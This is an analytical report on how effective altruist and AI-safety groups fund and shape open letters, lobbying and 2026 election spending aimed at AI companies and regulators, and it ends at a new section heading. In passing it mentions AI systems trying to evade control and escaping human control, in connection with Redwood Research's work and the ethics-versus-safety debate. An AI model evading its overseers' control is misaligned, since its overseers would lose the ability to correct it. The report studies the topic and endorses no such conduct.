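# How effective altruist and AI-safety groups have influenced open letters and advocacy aimed at AI companies and regulators

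## Who are the groups, what kinds of letters are there, and what would count as influence?

Since 2015, scientists, campaigners, company employees and legislators have published open letters about artificial intelligence (AI) to the companies that build it or the governments that might regulate it. Some signatories wanted more safety research, while others wanted a halt to development, a law, or plain answers to questions. The best-known letter dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called on every AI lab to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), a paper about the quarrel that followed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco,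 published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of the leading AI companies signed it.

Many of the people behind such letters have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and then tries to do it. Others take money from its donors. Critics, including Trump administration officials, infer that a small, wealthy network has manufactured the alarm about AI and uses it to steer companies and regulators. Testing that claim requires distinguishing between the groups, which disagree with one another, sometimes bitterly, and defining "influence", which can otherwise mean almost anything.

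### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The movement got its name on 3 December 2011, when seventeen people voted for it while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism, as MacAskill records in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. The founders treated charity as something like a mathematical problem, working out how many lives a dollar saves in each use and sending it where it saves the most. In the early years that mostly meant fighting disease and poverty in poor countries.

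The same arithmetic led part of the movement to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly, or most. If humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. When multiplied by all those lives, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can count for more than certain help for thousands of people now. Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sceptics distrust the multiplication because nobody can measure such small probabilities. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe within twenty years can want to prevent it without being a longtermist, which is one reason why worry about AI is poor evidence that a person belongs to EA.

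The worry is also older than the movement. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff, begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute at first meant to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but it turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that a superintelligent system might wipe out humanity. A subculture of self-described rationalists grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and mingled with EA during the 2010s.

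Campos and Schiff say that influence in the field shifted around 2015 and 2016 from MIRI to people from effective altruism who were less pessimistic. They thought the technical problems of safety were more tractable, and they expected AI to improve gradually. That expectation gave them a reason to work inside AI companies, because researchers could learn from each generation of models and only a handful of companies had them. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led the safety team at OpenAI for a time. Amodei then left to start Anthropic, and Christiano to start a research nonprofit. Meanwhile, Holden Karnofsky built up an AI programme at Open Philanthropy, which soon became the field's main funder. This grant-maker, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022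 and politicians began to take notice, the funders and many of the people they supported moved towards policy.

Nolan and Forlini write that adherents went to the AI companies because they believed in both the technology's promise and its power to destroy. The choice has split the movement ever since. Some think OpenAI and Anthropic are at least more careful than their rivals, while others think these companies did the most to start the AI race.

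About 2,000 people answered the effective altruism movement's own 2024 survey. Nolan and Forlini report that 68.8% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left, with an average age of 32.4. Since nobody keeps a register of effective altruists, nobody knows how well these respondents represent the rest. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. Asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents gave an average of 35.0% to longtermist causes and 36.6% to helping people in the near term. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% and 29.6%. So the people at an EA office or conference are probably keener on AI safety than the membership at large.

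Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledges that AI safety now gets the most emphasis within effective altruism, but says it is false to equate the two. He adds that global health has received much more of the money for years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

### Four circles that critics often lump together

*The past and future of AI safety*, a hostile essay published by From the New World, lumps together almost all the groups then doing policy work on AI. It describes them as "led by doomers", mostly with EA people and EA money, and names CAIS as the important one. "Doomer" is a usually unfriendly label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. The essay has a point about money, but it is much less useful for telling who takes orders from whom or who agrees with whom. That requires distinguishing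 at least four circles.

The smallest group consists of effective altruism's own organisations. They include the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, Giving What We Can, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Their day-to-day work consists of conferences, advice, research and pledges. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, so no one can sign a letter on its behalf.

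A wider circle of AI-safety groups takes money from EA donors without calling itself EA. CAIS is the clearest case. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a grant of $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022, six months before the extinction statement. According to press reports collected in *Dan Hendrycks and EA*, a post on an online forum, Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS, went through a programme of 80,000 Hours and took money from two EA funders, yet tells journalists that he is not an effective altruist. The post treats the denial as evasive. It may be, but the grant matters more for judging a letter, because it is on record and we have no record of his private beliefs.

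Campaigners for a pause or a ban are a separate group, and several are openly at odds with EA, the AI companies, or both. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and named it after FLI's letter of two months earlier. FLI is now its largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, was an EA organiser for a decade. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore tells EA members that "PauseAI is not an EA organization" and dates the break to 2023, when Open Philanthropy declined to explore a pause. Elmore accuses Open Philanthropy of serving Anthropic's interests but offers no evidence beyond the refusal. Ordinary EA members seem less hostile to PauseAI than EA's leaders are. One reader replied to Elmore that PauseAI had ranked very well when users of the movement's forum voted on where to donate.

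ControlAI, an offshoot of a London AI start-up, has persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. It does not hold demonstrations. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes that ControlAI's published plan contains more than 500 words attacking Open Philanthropy. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, which shows how widely the funder's money reaches, but it still published the criticism.

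MIRI's demands place it with the campaigners, since Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a halt until someone has a technical solution. Its history and funding make it harder to classify, because Open Philanthropy's grants helped sustain it. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks EA's net effect on AI risk is probably positive, though he is very uncertain. He objects most to EA's entanglement with Anthropic.

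The AI-ethics camp, which works on harms such as bias, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, opposes all three of these circles. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, charged effective altruism with driving AI research into "a race to proliferate harmful systems". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* traces the main disagreement to how likely each side thinks it is that AI systems will escape human control. People in AI ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, so they see money and attention spent on it as wasted or even harmful. People in AI safety think it likely enough that a policy dealing only with bias seems futile to them. The paper also warns that the two camps are partly caricatures and that many people belong to neither. The wish to slow AI down is not confined to one camp either. Campos and Schiff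 recount that Gebru wanted to launch a "Slow AI" movement in 2022 but attacked the call for a pause in 2023.

FLI and Encode do not clearly belong to any one circle. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It is funded by an endowment from a 2021 gift by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and it refuses money from AI companies. The endowment makes its claim of independence believable today. The ties were closer in earlier years, when Open Philanthropy funded FLI and, in explaining its view of the institute, mentioned FLI's existing relationships with campus EA groups. FLI is best seen as a funder and organiser in its own right, with demands close to those of the pause campaigners.

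Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth group when she was fifteen. Introducing an interview with Revanur, Qureshi describes its current allies as family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI-safety researchers. Encode's *Donate* lists among its funders FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on existential risk, along with the Archewell Foundation and others that have no special interest in extinction. Encode refuses donations from corporations and executives of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, but accepts them from the labs' ordinary employees. Two of its funders suggest a connection to EA, but the actors and mothers among its allies make it hard to describe as an EA front.

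### Five kinds of letter

Letters differ in who signs them and whom they address, and these two facts decide how a letter could work at all.

| Kind | Who signs | To whom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Experts, public figures or anyone who wishes | AI companies, governments, the public | FLI's call for a six-month pause, March 2023 |
| Employee letter | Current or former staff of AI companies | Their employers or governments | "A Right to Warn", June 2024, in which staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind sought protection for colleagues who report dangers |
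| Coalition letter to one company | Nonprofits, academics and other allies | A single company | The questions about OpenAI's restructuring that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, put to the company in August 2025 |
| Lawmakers' letter | Members of a legislature | Usually a company | Five US senators' questions to OpenAI about safety and whistleblowers, July 2024 |
| Counter-letter | Opponents of an earlier letter | The same audience | The reply to the pause letter by Gebru and three co-authors, March 2023 |

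A public statement works by attracting attention, so it depends on famous signatories. Campos and Schiff attribute the large news coverage of the CAIS statement mainly to the signatures of the AI companies' own chief executives. Employees who write to their employer have influence because they have inside knowledge and the company needs them. A coalition that writes to one company can threaten little beyond its reputation, whereas a legislator who gets a disappointing answer may hold hearings or draft a bill. Some documents fit more than one category. British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement, but it makes no demand of a particular company, so it is closer to a public statement with unusually powerful signatories.

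### Four questions, and why the last is the hardest

We can analyze any of these letters by asking who started it and wrote the text, who paid for the work, who signed it and why, and what changed because of it.

Grant databases, organisers' web pages and interviews can often show who wrote a letter and who paid for it. Motives are harder to establish, since people sign for many reasons and signing a one-sentence statement doesn't commit them to the organiser's other views. Even complete information about authorship, funding and motives would describe only what went into the letter, not what effect it had. An organisation with EA money might draft a letter, pay for the campaign and recruit every signatory, and the company might still ignore it, or might do what the letter asked because it had already decided to a month earlier.

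The last question concerns counterfactual influence: the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group or the letter. Put as a subtraction,

influence = outcome with the letter − outcome without it,

and only one of the two terms is ever open to observation. Suppose a bill had a 60% chance of passing and a letter raised it to 65%. The bill passes. The letter's share in that is five percentage points, however loudly its organisers celebrate and its enemies complain. Campos and Schiff explain the same idea with a researcher, Alice, who wins a grant to work on a problem that ten other teams are also working on. Her true effect may be small, because another team would probably have found her results anyway. The point carries over to advocacy. When many groups press for the same measure, each can take part in a success without having made much difference to it.

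Effective altruists have argued for years over such cases, which are hard to settle. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics within the AI-safety world say the grant helped the company succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from someone else, while the grant may have bought some say over safety. Both sides agree on who paid, how much, and what became of OpenAI. They disagree only about what would have happened without the grant, which no document can show.

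Comparing AI companies can provide limited evidence of influence. In a discussion under *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the EA Forum, a sceptic doubted that the AI-safety community had done much to advance interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, since companies have a commercial reason to understand their own products. A defender replied with figures comparing citations of the companies' recent papers with ratings of how seriously each company takes safety. This method is sound in principle because the companies share the same commercial incentive, so a difference between them needs another explanation. But it doesn't show whether the safety community made a company careful or went to work at companies that already were.

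Timing is more often misleading than helpful as evidence of a letter's influence. Elmore called FLI's pause letter "extremely effective" because it revealed that the public was receptive to a moratorium, and complained that effective altruists were still dismissing the idea as unrealistic. The public mood did shift in those months, but Campos and Schiff count three events that set off major news cycles in the spring of 2023: the pause letter, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google with a warning about the technology, and the CAIS statement. All three came soon after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention. The sequence is equally consistent with a powerful letter and with a public that was ready to worry about AI and would have done so without it.

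Elections raise the same difficulty. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics in the United States, reports that two groups opposed to the AI industry's political money together spent against ten candidates in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that all ten lost. Most were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the national swing toward Democrats.

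Good evidence of influence therefore has to help show what would have happened without the letter. It is strong evidence if a company announced one plan and then switched to another after a letter, with no other pressure in between. Internal documents and testimony from the person who made the decision are also strong evidence, especially if that person had no wish to flatter the signatories. It helps if a statute uses wording from a letter, though the same wording may have been in circulation before. Counts of signatures and press reports measure attention rather than influence.

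Advocacy can also have influence that no signatory intended. Campos and Schiff discuss the radical flank effect, in which extreme activists make moderate ones look reasonable and more attractive to negotiate with. Researchers have found that extremists can also discredit everyone associated with them. A call for a total halt that every company rejects may therefore have helped or hurt a mild transparency bill. Checking only whether the companies halted would miss either effect.

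## Who pays for the advocacy, and how does the money compare with the industry's?

Funding is the easiest part of the question to document, because large foundations publish their grants and US law requires election committees to report their spending. The records support the complaint that philanthropic work on severe AI risks depends heavily on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, funds most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that the funding is concentrated and appeals for other donors who could correct the organisation's blind spots. But much of this money pays for technical research and training rather than open letters or lobbying. The totals that politicians quote don't separate these uses, and the largest total also includes malaria programmes.

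### The main funders

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given the field a total of about $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and building up the field. The organisation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

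The grants it singles out give some idea of where the money goes. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, is due more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due $68 million over three years. A further $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that draws mathematicians into safety work. These grants total more than $300 million, and none of it pays for a campaign, although governments and newspapers cite Epoch's figures.

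A multi-year commitment is also larger than a year's payment. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the three-year commitment. A total of 2026 commitments therefore probably includes money that grantees will spend in 2028.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, estimates what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Its figures are often best guesses, and it counts some money twice because some funders give through others.

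| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant-maker, funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
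| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, founded in 2019 | $30M | $100M |
| Six smaller funders | Including Schmidt Sciences and the Long-Term Future Fund | $29M | about $50M |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and would supply about 56% in 2026. The bulletin's $400 million for 2025 exceeds the funder's own figure of $351 million, probably because the bulletin counted every public grant from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The forecasts deserve more caution than the 2025 figures. The Longview figure, for example, comes from doubling what its website showed for the first half of the year. The third-largest expected funder in 2026 is an AI company's foundation, which makes it harder to describe the money as coming from a single effective altruist source.

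The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller but closer to advocacy. Its 2025 round came to $34.92 million (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). A round in the second half of 2023 distributed $21.29 million (*SFF Grant & Application Announcements*), and the fund planned on $20 million to $40 million for 2026. Panels of recommenders assess the applicants, and Tallinn pays. The published lists are recommendations, some of which may never become grants (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). The bulletin lists Tallinn's stated priorities, which include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification of data centres, off-switches, and committees with a veto. Only governments or agreements between companies can bring these about, so achieving them requires advocacy.

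The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not depend on these grant rounds. Campos and Schiff report that it began with $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift, which the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt puts at $665 million, gave it an endowment far larger than Musk's contribution, so it no longer had to raise money.

The FTX Future Fund was the shortest-lived of the major funders. Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set it up in early 2022, and it closed when the exchange collapsed that November. It could not have paid for the campaigns that followed the 2023 letters, except through grants that recipients had not yet spent.

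### What the critics' totals count

Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, produced the first widely quoted total. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's alarm about AI, Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. The data came from funders' websites and public donation databases. Most of the money was Open Philanthropy's, with smaller amounts from Tallinn's fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The figure is credible, since Open Philanthropy's $330 million would make up about two thirds of it and Weiss-Blatt left out grants for nearer concerns such as privacy and jobs. But it covers nine years of spending across the whole field, including doctoral scholarships and theoretical computer science, while the article presents it as funding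 for an "x-risk" lobbying and publicity machine.

The same article wrongly attributed nearly 90% of FLI's funds to Musk, two years after Buterin's gift. Weiss-Blatt later corrected two totals on X, in a post preserved in a bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*. The half billion and a later total of $883 million had both left out FLI's $665 million, so the true figures were nearer $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By November 2025 the total had entered national politics. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that somebody had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

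The correction creates a new problem, because Open Philanthropy's entries are grants paid to other groups, whereas FLI's $665 million is a gift it received and may take decades to spend. A careless count will also include the same dollars twice whenever FLI passes some of the gift on to another group.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt raised the total to $2.879 billion, about 71% of it (roughly $2.04 billion) from Coefficient Giving. But Coefficient Giving's own figures add up to only about $850 million by the end of 2025: $330 million up to 2023, $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. More than half of its share must therefore be money committed or expected in 2026, unless it consists of grants that the funder doesn't class as AI safety. So the jump from half a billion to almost three billion dollars in three years mostly reflects one funder's very recent expansion, much of it multi-year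 commitments to research groups, and can't explain a letter published in 2023.

The totals don't separate policy and advocacy from other work, and general-support grants make a clean separation impossible, since a think tank can spend the same grant on a technical paper or a briefing for senators. Grant sizes allow a rough ceiling. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance gives a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year per grant. If half of the 226 public grants that the bulletin counted in 2025 had gone to governance, at $2 million each, they would have come to $226 million. That is more than half of everything the funder gave for AI that year, which is surely too much given what it spends on research. Tens of millions of dollars a year, perhaps somewhat over $100 million by 2026, seems a more sensible guess. That is still a lot of money in a young policy field,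 where a grant like the $5.16 million that the Center for AI Safety received in 2022 can sustain a national organisation.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, published by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a far larger number. It describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic that has "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It puts the network's political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

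About 86% of the headline sum has not been spent. It consists of pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their wealth, which is largely company stock. The pledges are to charity in general, though Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, says the founders made them "in their fight to manipulate American public opinion". The pledges' value depends on what the company turns out to be worth. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving and hopes to advise such donors, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that "we have basically no idea" how much will come or when.

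The $5.9 billion figure should be cut just as heavily. About $3.9 billion of it is the total of all the grants Coefficient Giving had made, for any cause. If the funder had spent about $850 million on AI by the end of 2025, roughly 22% of that total went to AI and the rest to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. Its funding for global health is still growing. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have promised $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, including at least $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The Bull Moose method would add this money to the AI total too.

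The rest of the $5.9 billion comes from other donors, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The report also counts the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors among the network's front groups, although both handle money for a wide range of progressive causes. The political giving is a similarly poor measure, because a donation to a Democratic presidential campaign may have little to do with AI. The group also applies its 99.8% figure inconsistently, to the whole donor class in the summary and to Anthropic's founders, board and employees in the press release.

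How the count was done matters more than who did it, but its source explains some of its reach. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blogger's critique, points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, an organisation close to Trump. The *New York Post* covered the report's claim about hidden money and quoted the director of Build American AI, but did not tell readers that the AI industry's main super PAC funds that group.

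The Bull Moose report is right that a few donors dominate the field, including Moskovitz and Tuna, and that fellowship programmes supported by their money have placed people in Congress and in federal agencies. But it gives no reason to think that AI advocacy has received anything like $5.9 billion.

### The 2026 elections

US tax law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, so most election money goes through super PACs and political nonprofits. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and political nonprofits can keep their donors secret.

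The industry moved first with Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation and a single federal law to override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million. Its money came mostly from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, who together gave another $25 million, according to Gage. By April 2026 the group said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

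Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, took the other side. Anthropic gave it $20 million early in 2026. By the end of June its organisers said they had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given nothing more by then, but Gage puts the company's total gifts at $40 million by November. The group supports Democrats through one super PAC, Republicans through another, and both through a third.

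Published counts of the two sides' spending seem to conflict because they include different things. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported an analysis that put spending by AI-safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. Gage took the figures for 6 November from a tracker that draws on federal election filings and is run by the publication Transformer, itself a Coefficient Giving grantee. An earlier version of the tracker, from Transformer's front page in April, shows how quickly the balance changed. In *Election 2026* (2026), the watchdog Tech Oversight tracked a different list of 17 committees that it connects with technology executives.

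| Count | Date (2026) | What it adds up | Safety side | Industry side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | April | Independent spending by selected PACs | $3.6M | $8.2M |
| Tech Oversight | 12 June | Spending by 17 PACs tied to technology executives | – | over $54M |
| Curi | 14 October | Groups' spending and individuals' donations | $48M | – |
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | 6 November | Independent spending by selected PACs | $44.4M | $27.9M |

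The safety side's November count ($44.4 million) is lower than its October count ($48 million), even though campaigns spend heavily in their last three weeks, because it leaves out more. The November figure covers only independent expenditures, which are sums a committee spends for or against a candidate without giving them to the campaign. The October figure also includes personal donations, such as those of researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. The lists of groups differ as well. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its staff choose which PACs to follow based on filings, news reports and company disclosures. Curi's article does not give a full list or say who made the analysis.

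Counts of the industry's money vary even more, so differences of a few million dollars between them mean little. Tech Oversight's June figure is almost twice what Transformer's tracker showed for the industry in November, because Tech Oversight follows different committees and uses tax records as well as election filings. Even figures from a single publication can disagree. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, a Transformer newsletter from October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million, slightly above the tracker's total for the whole industry side three weeks later. In South Carolina's Senate race, Gage found election commission records of $3.2 million in spending by the network, while press reports put it at $4.8 million.

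Groups' filings are a better guide to their money than their announcements. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, but by mid-October they had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left, which leaves some $90 million unaccounted for. Some of that may have gone to running costs and to Build American AI, the network's advocacy arm, and some may never have arrived, since Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after a revolt among OpenAI's staff. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future moved $10 million to each of two affiliates in the spring, so adding up every committee's receipts counts that $20 million twice. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reports that a former White House aide announced a $100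 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda in March, but that figure was a planned amount and belongs with the pledges of Anthropic's founders.

In the best available comparison, from Transformer, the groups it labels "pro-safety" outspent their opponents in elections by about 1.6 to 1. In April they had been behind by more than two to one. For two reasons, the final figure does not show that effective altruist money beat industry money.

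Much of the $80 million came from the AI industry. Anthropic, a frontier lab, gave $40 million, the largest known gift on the safety side. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its researchers also gave to the network's super PACs. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell who gave the rest.

The label also covers groups with little interest in human extinction. Guardrails Alliance draws on technology workers and on unions of teachers and professors. A former aide to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage calls these groups "AI populists" and says they care mainly about who controls the technology.

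At least some of the safety money was a reaction to the industry's. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that early fundraising by Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had prompted him to start giving. Public First Action's organisers gave the same explanation for their surge in donations. Fundraisers have an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat from an opponent, but the timing is consistent with their account. Leading the Future came first, and the safety side's spending grew about twelvefold between April and November.

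The election results don't show that the money worked. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In November the super PAC backed candidates in three competitive races and lost all three. Public First Action's network is a more telling comparison because it supported candidates from both parties with the same message. The Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception, so party explains the results better than AI money does.

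Companies also lobby all year round, and election money is a small part of what they spend on politics. US disclosure rules make them report how much they spend on federal lobbying but not how much goes to each issue, so a large technology company's total mixes AI with taxes, privacy and antitrust. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, notes that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, with more than 90 federal actions, repeated many of the industry lobbyists' talking points. As with open letters, similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because a White House that already favoured deregulation might have written much the same plan without the lobbyists.

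Spending by the safety side and the industry should be compared within the same kind of activity. The safety side spent somewhat more on elections in 2026, but neither side publishes a usable figure for policy work. Some critics conclude that the safety side has vastly more money because they compare Coefficient Giving's billion dollars with Leading the Future's $28 million, but that compares funding for alignment laboratories with spending on attack advertisements.

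### What a grant shows about control

A grant record proves that one organisation paid another, but not that the payer controls what the recipient says. That depends on the grant's terms, how badly the recipient needs the next grant, and what the recipient believed before it received any money.

The simplest thing to check about a grant is its terms. Earmarked grants pay for a particular piece of work, such as the public tracker of data centres for which Epoch AI received $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026. General support leaves the spending to the recipient. Earmarking gives the funder more control over the project, but an organisation that lives on general support from one donor has a stronger reason to keep that donor happy, because its rent and salaries depend on a renewal. The share of the budget that a donor provides therefore matters more than whether the grant is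 earmarked. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, which suggests that they also see the danger.

How grantees act when they disagree with the funder is better evidence. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, addressed the subject in *lukeprog's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread from when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. He denied that it shuns people who criticise AI companies, and posted examples of staff and grantees criticising them. After another participant questioned some of the names, a colleague of Muehlhauser's checked again and found that two writers for Vox's Future Perfect section were on the list by mistake, because Open Philanthropy had not funded the section. The remaining examples count against the idea that grantees must defend the companies.

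Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. In the same thread, a critic argued that this would make founders hesitate to work with conservatives. The critic also guessed that publicly attacking Moskovitz could lose a group its funding, even if the staff who recommend the grants didn't mind. Muehlhauser replied that plenty of other money was available for conservative groups and that good proposals were scarce. Both could be right, because people might not write proposals they expect a funder to dislike. Coefficient Giving has since confirmed in its appeal to other donors that some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures.

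A donor can influence advocacy without giving instructions, because its preferences decide which organisations come to exist, and the groups it funds sincerely hold the views that got them funded. An outsider who sees ten grantees sign the same letter can't tell whether the funder asked them to or chose ten groups that would have signed anyway. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an early account of its work, that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus on the most transformative kinds of AI. It responded by paying for scholarships, career advice and research centres to increase that number.

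More recently, Coefficient Giving's staff have gone further by helping to create new groups. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the funder, describes how they identify a gap, look for a suitable founder and help to set up the organisation. Projects they wanted to see included a scorecard for AI companies. Calling a group independent requires more evidence when the funder had the idea for it, found its leader and paid its first bills than when the group applied with its own plan. The founder may still defy the funder, but the group would probably not exist without the funder, which openly claims this kind of influence.

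Campos and Schiff find it "difficult to overstate" the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which let the funder express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels at once. They also note that early funders had to back people without the usual signs of credibility, because the field had no degrees or established university programmes. Without those signs, sharing the funder's outlook would naturally count for more. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the resulting community through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, because newcomers learn what to worry about from the same institutions that train them and later publish their work. This is a more serious charge than secret direction,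 because it would hold even if every signatory of every letter were sincere. But it does not show that the community's worry is mistaken, since universities and professions reproduce their own assumptions in similar ways and some of those assumptions are true.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk, gets most of its funding from Tallinn, who is also an investor in Anthropic. It has still issued three downgrades. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article otherwise critical of the arrangement, takes these as a sign that SaferAI's ratings are not simply friendly. The article objects that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest, and disclosure would help readers judge its next rating.

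The other case is OpenAI, whose president became one of the largest donors to the super PAC that fights AI regulation. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in its early years, but any influence over safety that the money bought did not last once the company could raise billions elsewhere. A small advocacy group with no other donor is in a much weaker position than OpenAI. When Open Philanthropy declined to explore a pause in 2023, people who wanted to campaign for one had to look for other funding.

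## How were the big public statements of 2015 to 2025 organised, and why did people sign them?

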